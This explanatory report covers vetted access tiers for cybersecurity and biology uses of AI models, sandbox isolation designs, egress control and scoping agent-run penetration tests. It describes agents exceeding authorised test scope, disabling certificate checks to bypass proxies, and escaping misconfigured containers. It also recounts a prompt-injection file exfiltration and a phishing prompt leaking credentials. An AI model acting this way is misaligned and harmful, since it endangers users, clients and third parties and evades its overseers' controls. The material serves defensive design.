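| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
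| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red adds advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and is normally open only to organisations. An independent researcher with Blue can therefore get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. This arrangement is closer to Toh and Jain's principle than Anthropic's is, because a more capable model can require a higher tier even when the user's work stays the same. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users reduced refusals on Astra.

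Approval alone doesn't unlock Daybreak either. An owner has to enable it for particular staff or API projects, and the user then has to turn it on for a request. Daybreak is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the API, recent models use standard safeguards unless the program explicitly requests Daybreak. A tester can therefore keep the standard safeguards for ordinary work, but someone who breaks into the tester's account can also turn Daybreak on.

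Google's position is less clear. It gave defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but that release did not determine which safeguards it lifted for them. Google Cloud customers can also use Anthropic's tiers after linking their accounts to Anthropic, which decides whom to approve.

### A firm with 60 testers

A penetration-testing firm with 60 testers that wanted to use Claude on its clients' systems would need Red Team Access. Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing, and Specialized Access is for systems such as power grids and has only 25 seats. Red Team Access has 75 seats, enough for the testers, but every administrator of the account also takes up a seat. If the firm had twenty administrators who weren't testers, it would use 80 seats, and all the testers would lose access until it removed five people.

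The firm must apply from a Claude Console or Enterprise account, attest to the controls in Anthropic's table, and provide evidence of competence such as an accreditation. It should leave sales staff out of the workspace and could put its own defensive team on Defense Access.

Approval for a tier covers only internal use, meaning work on a firm's own code and infrastructure. Work for clients needs further approval, most likely as a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and give clients only finished work they have reviewed. A client might get a report or patched code but never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm has to explain how the service runs and name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Each additional service needs its own application.

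Suppose the firm also wants a website where clients can tell the model what to test. Anthropic calls this an unconstrained product and doesn't yet accept applications for it. It accepts applications for constrained products, whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but only for defensive work under Defense Access. The firm could propose a tool that suggests patches, but it couldn't sell automated penetration testing this way.

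The distinction matters because a malicious person with direct access can keep steering the model towards something harmful. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or an alert. The company uses this design in its Claude Security product, where Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns findings with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The distinction also matters because Anthropic has vetted the testing firm but not all of its clients' employees, and an open prompt box would give those employees some of the firm's permissions.

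Restricting the model to fixed outputs still leaves some risk. The client supplies the code that the model reads, and that code could contain a prompt injection. The client could also submit somebody else's code and use the resulting list of serious flaws to attack it. In a managed service, the firm's staff review the work and may notice either problem, but a constrained product has to detect them automatically.

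OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to this firm. Testers working under contract seem to have the explicit permission that OpenAI requires, but OpenAI also bars customers from using Daybreak for their own customers, reselling access or embedding it in a product. The firm would be wise to ask OpenAI before relying on its contracts. Security vendors have another route, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. When it launched in June, participants could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in products and services for customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

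### When the dangerous output is text

Access tiers are harder to make safe for biology than for security. A security tier can require company-controlled devices and restricted networks, but these controls do little when the answer itself is dangerous, as it usually is in biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and then narrowed the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in testing, an August update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Ordinary health and classroom questions benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still went to the weaker model because Anthropic's tests showed that Fable could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

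Professionals can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology, though some remain. Members of the cyber programme have to apply separately.

The tier described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* gives vetted organisations OpenAI's mainline models for uses such as vaccine development, public health and genomics. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. Under this programme, models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weapons or other acute risks. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies managed access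 to AI tools built for biology.

The duties in OpenAI's biology research tier mainly concern people. The customer confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, and separates the duties of staff with special privileges. A named person must watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. These measures are sensible, but they depend on colleagues noticing that something is wrong, which may be difficult when a scientist working alone asks for a plausible protocol.

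Two safeguards that work fairly well in cybersecurity are less effective in biology. A tier can require the consent of a server's owner before a user attacks it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who might catch a disease. Fixed outputs also help less, because a software patch normally removes a vulnerability, whereas the finished product of a molecular design tool might itself be the hazard.

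The remaining safeguards are the choice of user and the content filter. Anthropic gives two examples of legitimate work that a filter can't reliably distinguish from misuse. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter can still refuse an openly stated plan for a weapon, but when a vaccine laboratory and an attacker need help with the same steps, the provider has to rely mainly on having chosen trustworthy users.

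### Approved and still blocked

Approved testers often complain that the interruptions continue. Sometimes the cause is only a setting, as a tester may be in the wrong workspace or may have left Daybreak off. The Daybreak setting is easy to miss with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, because the model appears in the menu and answers ordinary questions whether or not Daybreak is on.

Other blocks come from safeguards that still apply to approved users. If a request seems offensive, high-risk or too ambiguous, a system-level message may stop, slow or redirect it, or the model itself may refuse. OpenAI says Daybreak was never meant to remove every safeguard. It tells users to check their model and settings and, if a clearly defensive request still fails, to contact support with a brief description of the task that leaves out exploit targets and confidential client data. That protects the client, but it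 may also remove the details that would show the request was legitimate.

Anthropic accepts more of the blame and says it is still reducing false positives on approved work. It also suggests checking that the work falls within the user's tier. Defense Access, for example, doesn't cover penetration testing. Neither company's help pages show how often approved users are blocked by mistake, so applicants can't tell how much approval would help. A firm with a two-week testing contract would do well to try the model on a typical job before promising a client anything.

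### Losing a tier

Because the provider hosts the model, it can withdraw access. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a grant at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. OpenAI can end an individual's approval if the user turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key. The user keeps the ordinary account and its chats but must verify again to regain approval, and might not be readmitted. In biology, OpenAI can suspend an organisation without a refund.

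Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new users and will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. Red Hot Cyber reported that all Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 at once when Anthropic switched it off in June. An organisation that depends on one provider for urgent security work needs another way to do it.

Withdrawing a customer's access blocks further requests to the model, but it can't retrieve an exploit the customer has already saved or stop a program the model has already started on the customer's machine.

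## Isolating the code that the model runs

The computer that runs the code has to enforce the limits on it. Suppose the model writes a script that opens a log file and counts the failed logins. The counting needs only the processor and the script's own memory, so the script can do it without help. To open the file, the script has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. It also needs a system call to start another program or send data over a network.

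The kernel opens the file only if the script's user account has permission. The kernel can read and change everything on the machine, so a flaw in how it handles one system call can give a program far more power than its user account has. Linux has more than 300 system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes the small virtual machines that Amazon built for its cloud, reports that a trivial program needs 15 of them.

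Sandboxes restrict or redirect these requests. Designs differ in where they do this, and so in how much software must be free of exploitable flaws for the boundary to hold.

### Where each design intercepts a request

A process sandbox is the lightest design. The script runs as an ordinary program on the host (the real machine), but the host's kernel applies extra rules to it. The kernel blocks the script from opening files outside the permitted folders, for example. macOS has such a sandbox, called Seatbelt, and a tool called bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. This works only if the rules are right and the parts of the kernel the script can still reach have no exploitable flaw. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox that Google released in 2018, point out that it is extremely difficult to write reliable rules for a program nobody has seen before, and model-written code is nearly always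 new in this way.

A container also gives the code its own view of the machine, using several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give the code a separate list of processes, users and network connections. Control groups, or cgroups, cap its use of the processor and memory, and a filter called seccomp blocks selected system calls. The script can access only the files in its container, but the host's kernel still opens them. Agache and colleagues consider seccomp the most important of these features for security. But a typical Ubuntu Linux installation from 2015 needed 224 different system calls to run without problems, so a filter that allows them all leaves much of the kernel exposed, and a stricter one breaks programs.

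How well a sandbox isolates code depends as much on its settings as on its design. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five sandbox products for AI agents. The only one based on ordinary containers revealed ten details of the host to the code inside, including the exact kernel version, which anyone could use to look up published flaws. It also started containers in a mode that turned off the usual seccomp filter, and customers couldn't restore the filter without changing the product's source code.

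gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the real one. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that rules out many common memory errors. If a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. To open a file stored on the host, the Sentry gets help from a slightly more privileged process, the Gofer. It then reads the file by making its own system call and doesn't pass the script's call through.

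Young, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) that gVisor offered programs 211 Linux system calls while using only 55 itself. By 2026 its filter allowed 84, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. To break out, an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry, gVisor's own kernel, and another in the part of the host's kernel that those calls can reach. The two kernels share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. According to its *Security Model*, gVisor relies on the host to defend against some attacks, notably side channels, in which a program infers secrets from traces such as the timing of shared hardware.

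A microVM uses the processor's virtualisation features to enforce the boundary. The script has its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which opens the file from a virtual disk. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor provides this disk and turns reads from it into reads from real storage. The design assumes the guest kernel may be hostile, so a script that takes it over still controls only the microVM.

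The boundary then depends on the monitor, the processor and KVM, the part of Linux that manages virtualisation. Amazon tried to keep its monitor, Firecracker, small. It has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a widely used alternative, has over 1.4 million. Firecracker imitates only a few devices and gives the guest a disk instead of a shared folder, because the code that handles file systems is large and complex. A wrapper called the jailer also sandboxes the monitor, in case code in the guest exploits a flaw in the monitor. The filter on the monitor allowed 24 system calls in 2020 and 55 in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests.

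A full virtual machine works much like a microVM but imitates a more complete computer. QEMU supports more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound, and can run Windows, which Firecracker can't without major changes. Each device it imitates adds code that a hostile guest could attack. A full virtual machine is therefore more compatible than a microVM but no more secure, and may well be less secure.

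### What isolation costs

The table gives measurements by Young and colleagues for containers and gVisor, and by Agache and colleagues for the virtual machines. These are several years old, so they are only rough guides. The start-up times aren't directly comparable, because those for containers and gVisor include the overhead of Docker, the software that manages the containers, and the time to remove each container afterwards.

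| Design | What must be free of exploitable flaws | Start-up | Extra memory | What may not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The rules and the host kernel they leave reachable | Very short | No second kernel | Programs that need something the rules forbid |
| Container | The settings and the host kernel they leave reachable | 1.0 s, including removal | No second kernel | Programs that need a blocked system call |
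| gVisor | Either the Sentry or the host kernel, since an attacker needs a flaw in both | 1.1 s, including removal | About 15 MB | Programs that use Linux features gVisor lacks |
| Firecracker microVM | The monitor, KVM and the processor | Under 125 ms | About 3 MB, plus the guest kernel | Windows, and software that needs special hardware |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | The same, with a far larger monitor | Typically seconds | About 131 MB, plus the guest system | Very little |

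How much gVisor slows code while it runs depends on what the code does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, it doesn't slow pure calculation, but it does slow system calls. Intercepting a call takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary Linux call, according to an account of gVisor's use at the Chinese payments company Ant (gVisor, 2021). Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file took 216 times as long in gVisor as in a container when the file was outside the sandbox, and 12 times as long when it was in gVisor's own memory. A script that reads one big log will therefore run at nearly normal speed, while a program that opens thousands of small files could run very slowly.

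In 2020, Firecracker could perform only around 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Amazon expected to fix this.

Compatibility used to be a larger objection to gVisor, which lacks any Linux feature that nobody has reimplemented for it. In April 2026, Tencent engineers reported on the gVisor blog that they had compared 74,379 runs of coding tests in gVisor and in ordinary containers. The pass rate was 86.78% in the containers. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after fixes, so the remaining failures had little to do with gVisor. GitLab's *gVisor Runner Pipeline Failures* (2026) reports that about 60% of jobs succeeded at first and 88.4% after a month of fixes. Both companies had engineers to track down the problems, whereas a small testing firm might find that one of its tools doesn't work in gVisor and be unable to fix it.

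Tencent also preferred gVisor to microVMs because of cost. It says microVMs have to run directly on physical servers, while gVisor can run inside ordinary rented virtual machines.

### Three products and their users

Anthropic uses a different design in each of three products, largely because their users differ in how well they can supervise the model. claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in gVisor containers, mainly to protect those servers and isolate customers from one another. Claude cannot access the user's own files there, and its workspace does not last beyond the session.

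Claude Code would be much less useful under those limits, because developers want it to work on their own files with their own tools. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers could judge these requests, but developers approved about 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

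Users approved 93% of the requests, so the prompts stopped few actions while using up the attention that users needed for the dangerous ones. The approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless, since most requests were presumably harmless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful ones users caught.

Anthropic added a process sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude can write inside the project folder without asking, and network access is off by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, but people are more likely to read a prompt when they see one instead of six.

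An approval prompt is also a weaker barrier than a sandbox. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools leave the project folder, but a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Interactive terminal sessions now default to auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task, so Anthropic recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

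The process sandbox also has gaps. In Claude for Government, Anthropic's edition for public agencies, users can exempt particular commands from the sandbox, and coding sessions on Windows have no operating-system sandbox. A security team with Windows laptops would have to supply its own virtual machine.

The third product, Claude Cowork, does general office work on the user's desktop. Its typical user can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on users to approve commands. Cowork runs the code in a local virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. Claude could still damage the selected folders, but it can't reach the rest of the computer.

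Anthropic concludes that isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the model. For vetted security professionals, that ability depends on attention as well as skill. A penetration tester can read the agent's commands, but if it runs overnight with nobody watching, the tester needs as strong a boundary as an office worker who can't read them.

### Inside or outside the boundary

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code, and no program outside could let a command skip the sandbox. Claude Code has such a program, and a malicious instruction or a tired user's click can cause it to run a command unprotected. But when Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine.

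Anthropic judged that moving the loop out of the virtual machine has minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code. The move also has a security advantage, since code that takes over the virtual machine can't then tamper with the loop or its records. But the loop may have other tools that run outside the virtual machine. In Claude for Government, the file tools, web fetching and connections to services such as Microsoft 365 all run in the desktop application. The application's own checks limit them, and Anthropic has found its own custom software less dependable than established sandboxes. For an unrestricted model, it would be safer to keep the loop outside and let it access files only by running commands inside the sandbox.

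Somebody also has to decide which host folders to mount, or make available inside the sandbox. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The last option prevents Claude from removing a file but presumably not from overwriting its contents. A mounted folder may contain a symbolic link, which points to a file somewhere else, so the software has to find a path's actual destination before deciding whether to allow access.

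A sandbox should limit what the agent can read as carefully as what it can write. By default, the process sandbox in Claude for Government's coding sessions lets commands read any file that the user's account can open, although administrators can block this. A tester's laptop may hold reports on several clients, but the agent needs only the files for the current one.

A "read-only" label may not protect every copy of the data. According to Anthropic's *Security model* for customers who run their own sandboxes, making a memory store (notes that an agent keeps between sessions) read-only prevents changes to the copy on Anthropic's servers. Commands in the sandbox can still alter the local copy, and the agent may read the altered version later in the session.

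The simplest way to remove changes made during a session is to destroy the sandbox afterward, as claude.ai does with its files. Otherwise, a hostile instruction left in a file during one job could affect the next, and one client's data could turn up in another client's project. Each new session then has to load its tools and files again, but snapshots reduce the delay. In November 2026, gVisor restored a saved sandbox with 2 GiB of memory in 939 milliseconds from disk, or 71 milliseconds if the host already had the saved sandbox in memory. A snapshot also restores any hostile file that was present when it was made, so the team should take it before the agent starts work.

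Amazon's Lambda service reuses a microVM for repeated runs of one customer's function, but for no more than 12 hours. Customers who run their own sandboxes for Claude have to check that the clean-up has happened, because the program that manages a session leaves its working copy of the agent's memory behind if it stops before completing its shutdown steps.

### When the model can attack its own sandbox

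A model that is good at finding flaws in a client's software may also be good at finding them in its own sandbox. Most programs fail when the kernel refuses a request, but an agent can try one alternative after another. An unrestricted model is also less likely to refuse to do so.

AISI built a benchmark to measure how well models can escape from containers, and put each container inside a hardened virtual machine to keep any agent that escaped isolated from real systems. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that leading models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes. This is a reason to check any container's settings before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the same models could escape from a well-configured microVM.

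Outdated software creates a similar weakness. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that sandbox engine developers usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on those engines took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt the fixes. A customer could therefore choose a strong design and still run the model in a sandbox with publicly known flaws. One microVM engine had no published flaws, but it also had no public programme of automated testing and no academic study, so perhaps nobody had looked hard enough. The researchers measured how exposed each sandbox was but did not try to break out, so their results don't show how a capable model would fare against the better ones.

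A provider could also have an unrestricted model attack a copy of the sandbox, and fix any flaws it finds before giving customers access. If the model finds none, that is encouraging, but a later model might succeed. Combining different sandbox designs also helps. If gVisor runs inside a virtual machine, for instance, the model has to defeat two boundaries built from largely different code.

### Matching the sandbox to the job

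Log analysis usually needs the least isolation. The model writes fairly ordinary code to search and count, although an attacker may have planted instructions in the logs. gVisor is a sensible default. It can run without virtualisation hardware, which the Kubernetes project, developer of a widely used system for managing containers, lists as one reason to choose it. The team should mount the logs read-only and provide a separate folder for results. If the job involves many small files, copying them into the sandbox's own memory first should reduce the slowdown. A process sandbox might be enough for a developer who is watching the agent and has nothing else sensitive on the machine.

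Running malware for analysis requires stronger isolation. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, a newsletter guide for engineering managers (manveerc, 2026), recommends gVisor or a microVM for model-written code but hardware virtualisation for programs presumed hostile. Malware belongs in the second group however the model behaves. A Linux sample can run in a microVM, but a Windows sample needs a full virtual machine. Either way, the analyst should copy the sample in, mount no folders from the host, and destroy the machine afterwards. If the model only reads the malware's code, gVisor is probably adequate.

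When a sandbox is used to validate exploits, the results also have to match what would happen on the client's system. An exploit for a flaw in the Linux kernel would probably fail in gVisor even if the client's server was vulnerable, because gVisor doesn't contain Linux's code. In an ordinary container, the exploit would attack the host's kernel, which might be a different version from the client's and which everything else on the machine depends on. The tester needs a virtual machine with the same kernel as the client. Firecracker can't boot every kernel, so this may have to be a full virtual machine. The agent should work from a separate virtual machine, so that a successful exploit can't interfere with the agent's tools or files. If the flaw is in the virtualisation software, a virtual machine isn't a safe boundary, so the test should run on a separate physical computer that holds nothing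 of value.

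## Controlling network access and credentials

A sandbox protects the computer it runs on, but code inside it can harm other people without escaping if it has internet access. For example, an attack on a hospital's web server is a series of network requests, and a sandbox with open internet access lets them out just as it lets out a search query. Even a flawless microVM wouldn't stop the attack, because the attack doesn't need to cross the boundary between the microVM and its host.

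Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a guide to the sandboxes it hosts for customers' agents, warns that code with unrestricted networking can post data, submit forms and create accounts on other people's sites. By default, commands run without anyone's approval, and an agent may try another route after a site blocks it. Code can also send files and passwords out of the sandbox, and any page the agent reads may contain a prompt injection. Anthropic blocks some destinations even when networking is unrestricted, but a blocklist doesn't limit what the agent does at destinations that aren't on it.

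Egress control, the restriction of traffic leaving a sandbox, can mean anything from no network at all to a proxy that reads every request.

### From no network to an inspecting proxy

Code without network access can still work on local files, which is enough for searching logs or studying malware. Many other jobs need to download something first. For these, the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex has a setup phase that can use the network to install software. The agent then works offline unless the customer has enabled network access. OpenAI removes the customer's secrets before the agent starts.

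The agent has to reach its model. An agent loop running outside the sandbox can make that connection while the sandbox stays offline. If the loop runs inside, the sandbox needs a route to the model's API but perhaps to nothing else. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, lets an agent reach one model address, a gateway to its tools and the service that looks up domain names. The sandboxes that run code typically get no outside access.

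Programming usually requires more than this, so many products use an allowlist of domains. A single setting can make the list much longer than the customer realises. Anthropic's option for package managers, the tools that download software libraries, allows access to 36 hosts. A customer who wanted only Python libraries would also be allowing access to GitHub, GitLab and the main JavaScript registry, where people can publish as well as download.

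An allowlist works only if code can't bypass the proxy that enforces it. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, 2026), by an engineer at the software company V7, describes several attempts to prevent this. Programs could easily ignore settings that directed them to the proxy. An internal Docker network blocked direct connections out but still allowed DNS lookups, in which code can hide data. V7 uses a firewall that allows connections only to the proxy, which looks up every name itself. The proxy refuses the connection if a permitted name resolves to a private address, such as the one where a cloud machine can get temporary credentials. It also connects only to the address it checked, so changing the name's address after the check can't redirect the connection.

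*Tracekit Box* (2026) lists these weak points and adds domain fronting, in which an encrypted connection names one host and the request inside it names another. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so Anthropic warns that code could use this technique to reach hosts outside the list.

An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on, so it can let code read from a public repository but not write to a private one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a simpler control, in which customers choose the permitted domains and HTTP methods (the part of a web request that distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data). For inspection to work, every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and programs that accept only one particular certificate may stop working. simedw warns that agents are good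 at finding out that they can get around this by turning off certificate checks, and that the disabled checks can end up in the code they write.

These controls don't affect traffic that takes another path. Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, while its web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules. Anthropic says the allowlist in Claude for Government covers web fetching in Chat and Cowork, but not web search or connections to services such as Microsoft 365. A security team has to check each tool the agent can use, not just the sandbox's allowlist.

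### An approved domain and everything it can do

Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported on 14 January that the security firm PromptArmor found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function and which also stores files for customers. PromptArmor's attack used a malicious file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the user's folder to the attacker's Anthropic account.

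The virtual machine and Anthropic's proxy both worked as designed. The proxy checked the request's destination against the list, but no control checked whose account the request used.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations. A proxy that checks only the destination treats all requests to one host alike, even though a large service does many different things at the same address. Permitting the host therefore permits every function it offers, for any account whose credentials the code has, including credentials that an attacker supplied. It isn't enough for the host's owner to be trustworthy, since the files left through Anthropic's own host, which the company presumably trusted.

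The argument is weaker for a site that only serves documentation, where code can't open an account or store a file. But code could still encode a little data in its page requests, which the site's owner can see.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. A request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code with full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy.

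The repair protects only one host, and every other host on an allowlist needs its own fix for the same problem. Limiting each credential to one domain doesn't solve it. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose GitHub token works only with GitHub's API. The agent could still use that token to copy private code to a public GitHub page. To prevent this, the proxy would have to check which operation the agent is requesting, or the token would have to lack permission to publish.

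### Keeping secrets outside

A credential proxy keeps passwords and keys out of the sandbox, so code running there can't leak them. The agent sends a request with a placeholder where the credential should be. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the destination may receive the credential, replaces the placeholder with the real credential and forwards the request. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this arrangement, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar broker for third-party credentials.

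In Claude Code, a customer can specify which hosts should receive a particular secret. If the customer specifies none, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret in any request that contains it and goes to a host on the allowlist. If the customer forgets to turn on decryption, the server receives only the placeholder, so the login fails but the secret isn't exposed.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one credential vault in September. The real service had to accept a call, and unrelated services had to receive no key. All five checks of this kind passed. The test was small and covered only one platform, but without the requirement that a call succeed, a sandbox with no network connection would have looked equally secure.

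The sandbox often needs its own credential, if only to identify itself to the proxy. That credential should expire quickly and permit very little. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credential stays on Anthropic's servers, and the virtual machine holds a short-lived credential for that session alone. OpenAI assumes that an agent's code can read the key in its environment, so the key can't authorise any API action except connecting the environment to OpenAI.

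Separate credentials also make it easier to stop one session without locking the user out. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives each virtual machine its own token. If an agent starts misbehaving, Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's credentials.

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without seeing it. An attacker who takes over the agent through a prompt injection can't steal the key for later use, but can make any request the key permits while the session lasts. A key that can only read a database is therefore much safer to put behind a proxy than one that can delete the database.

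### When the user asks for the leak

In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a phishing email. It looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained routine setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

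The 24 successes all came from one well-written prompt, so they don't establish a general success rate for this kind of attack. They do show that the usual safeguards help little when the instruction comes from the user. Defences against prompt injection look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. Identity checks wouldn't have helped either, since the user was a real employee. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

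Limits on files and network traffic don't depend on what the user wants. If Claude's commands can't read the credentials folder, they can't send the credentials anywhere. If the network blocks connections to the attacker's server, the credentials stay on the machine even after Claude has read them. Using both limits is better because an attacker might find a permitted host to send the data through, as in the Cowork case. Without file limits, a command could also change a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use it to reach the network.

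The customer has to configure these limits, because Claude Code's default settings wouldn't reliably have stopped the leak. Its sandbox is off by default. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read most of the computer, including credential files, unless the customer blocks access to those files. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code may ask the user for permission, but a user who has just fallen for a phishing email might well say yes. A strict allowlist blocks the connection without asking the user.

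### A penetration test on live systems

An authorised penetration test is harder to contain, because the agent must attack a real system belonging to someone else. For example, if a firm with Red Team Access has a contract to test a client's online shop, the agent can't run the test without network access to the shop.

Telling the agent which systems are in scope isn't enough. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models security tasks with the scope written in plain language, and their scores for keeping to it ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers working with language models, describes a model that found an excluded part of a network and tested it without further instruction. In another session, a tester picked an out-of-scope option that the model had suggested. The model treated this as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the network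 wasn't in the original scope. OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Cyber made such violations much rarer, but the safety of neighbouring systems that don't belong to the client shouldn't depend on that training.

The firm should therefore turn the contract into network rules. For an invented client, they might look like this.

| Traffic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Anything not listed below | Deny, including direct name lookups and IPv6 |
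| shop.example.com and api.example.com | Allow web requests on port 443, if the name leads to 203.0.113.10 or 203.0.113.11 |
| Payment, password-reset and account-deletion pages on those hosts | Deny |
| login.example.net, run by an outside login provider | Allow only the requests needed to sign in with the test account |
| The testing firm's callback server | Allow the agent to read its log |
| Rate | At most ten requests a second |
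| Time | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., 7 to 18 December; deny at other times |

The callback server is needed to detect flaws that show up only when the client's system contacts an outside machine. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a test on a university's network, the agents were told to host such tools themselves, which avoids sending details of a flaw to a third party's server. The table has no rule for the model's API, because the agent loop runs outside the sandbox.

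The rules name exact hosts because contracts are often vague. The sample contract in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) covers "all subdomains of \*.example.com" and permits only GET and HEAD requests, which normally just read pages. The firm would have to ask whether the contract covers example.com itself, since Anthropic's allowlists would exclude it under that wildcard. Logging in normally takes a POST request, so a literal reading would also keep the agent out of password-protected pages.

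Companies that sell automated penetration tests restrict their agents' network access. XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible* describes a proxy that can block pages completely or allow them only for login, and the agent can't expand the scope after launch. Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope* describes restrictions by page and HTTP method. Aikido says one of its agents followed an application's behaviour towards production systems until a network rule blocked the request. These are the vendors' own accounts, but blocking requests to unlisted addresses is a well-understood use of a firewall.

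The firm should test the rules before starting the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluated coding agents in restricted environments, first ran probes to confirm that forbidden connections and attempts to bypass the proxy failed, and that permitted work still succeeded. If a required probe gave the wrong result, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started again. The same check would catch an environment that its owner wrongly believes is offline, a mistake that occurred in some of the 2026 incidents.

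Even with working rules, some people outside the contract remain exposed.

With shared hosting, the shop's address may also serve other companies' sites. The proxy can reject requests that name those sites, but a crash or an exploit that takes over the whole server would still affect them. Before the test, the firm should find out whether anyone else uses the server and, if so, ask the client for a separate copy of the shop to test.

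If the shop redirects the agent to another company's site, the agent has to make a new request, which the proxy can refuse. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that without a rule blocking such requests, the firm might learn only from the report that the agent had acted illegally. But the proxy handles only traffic from the sandbox. If a test causes the client's own server to contact another company, that request leaves from the client's network, and only the client's firewall can stop it.

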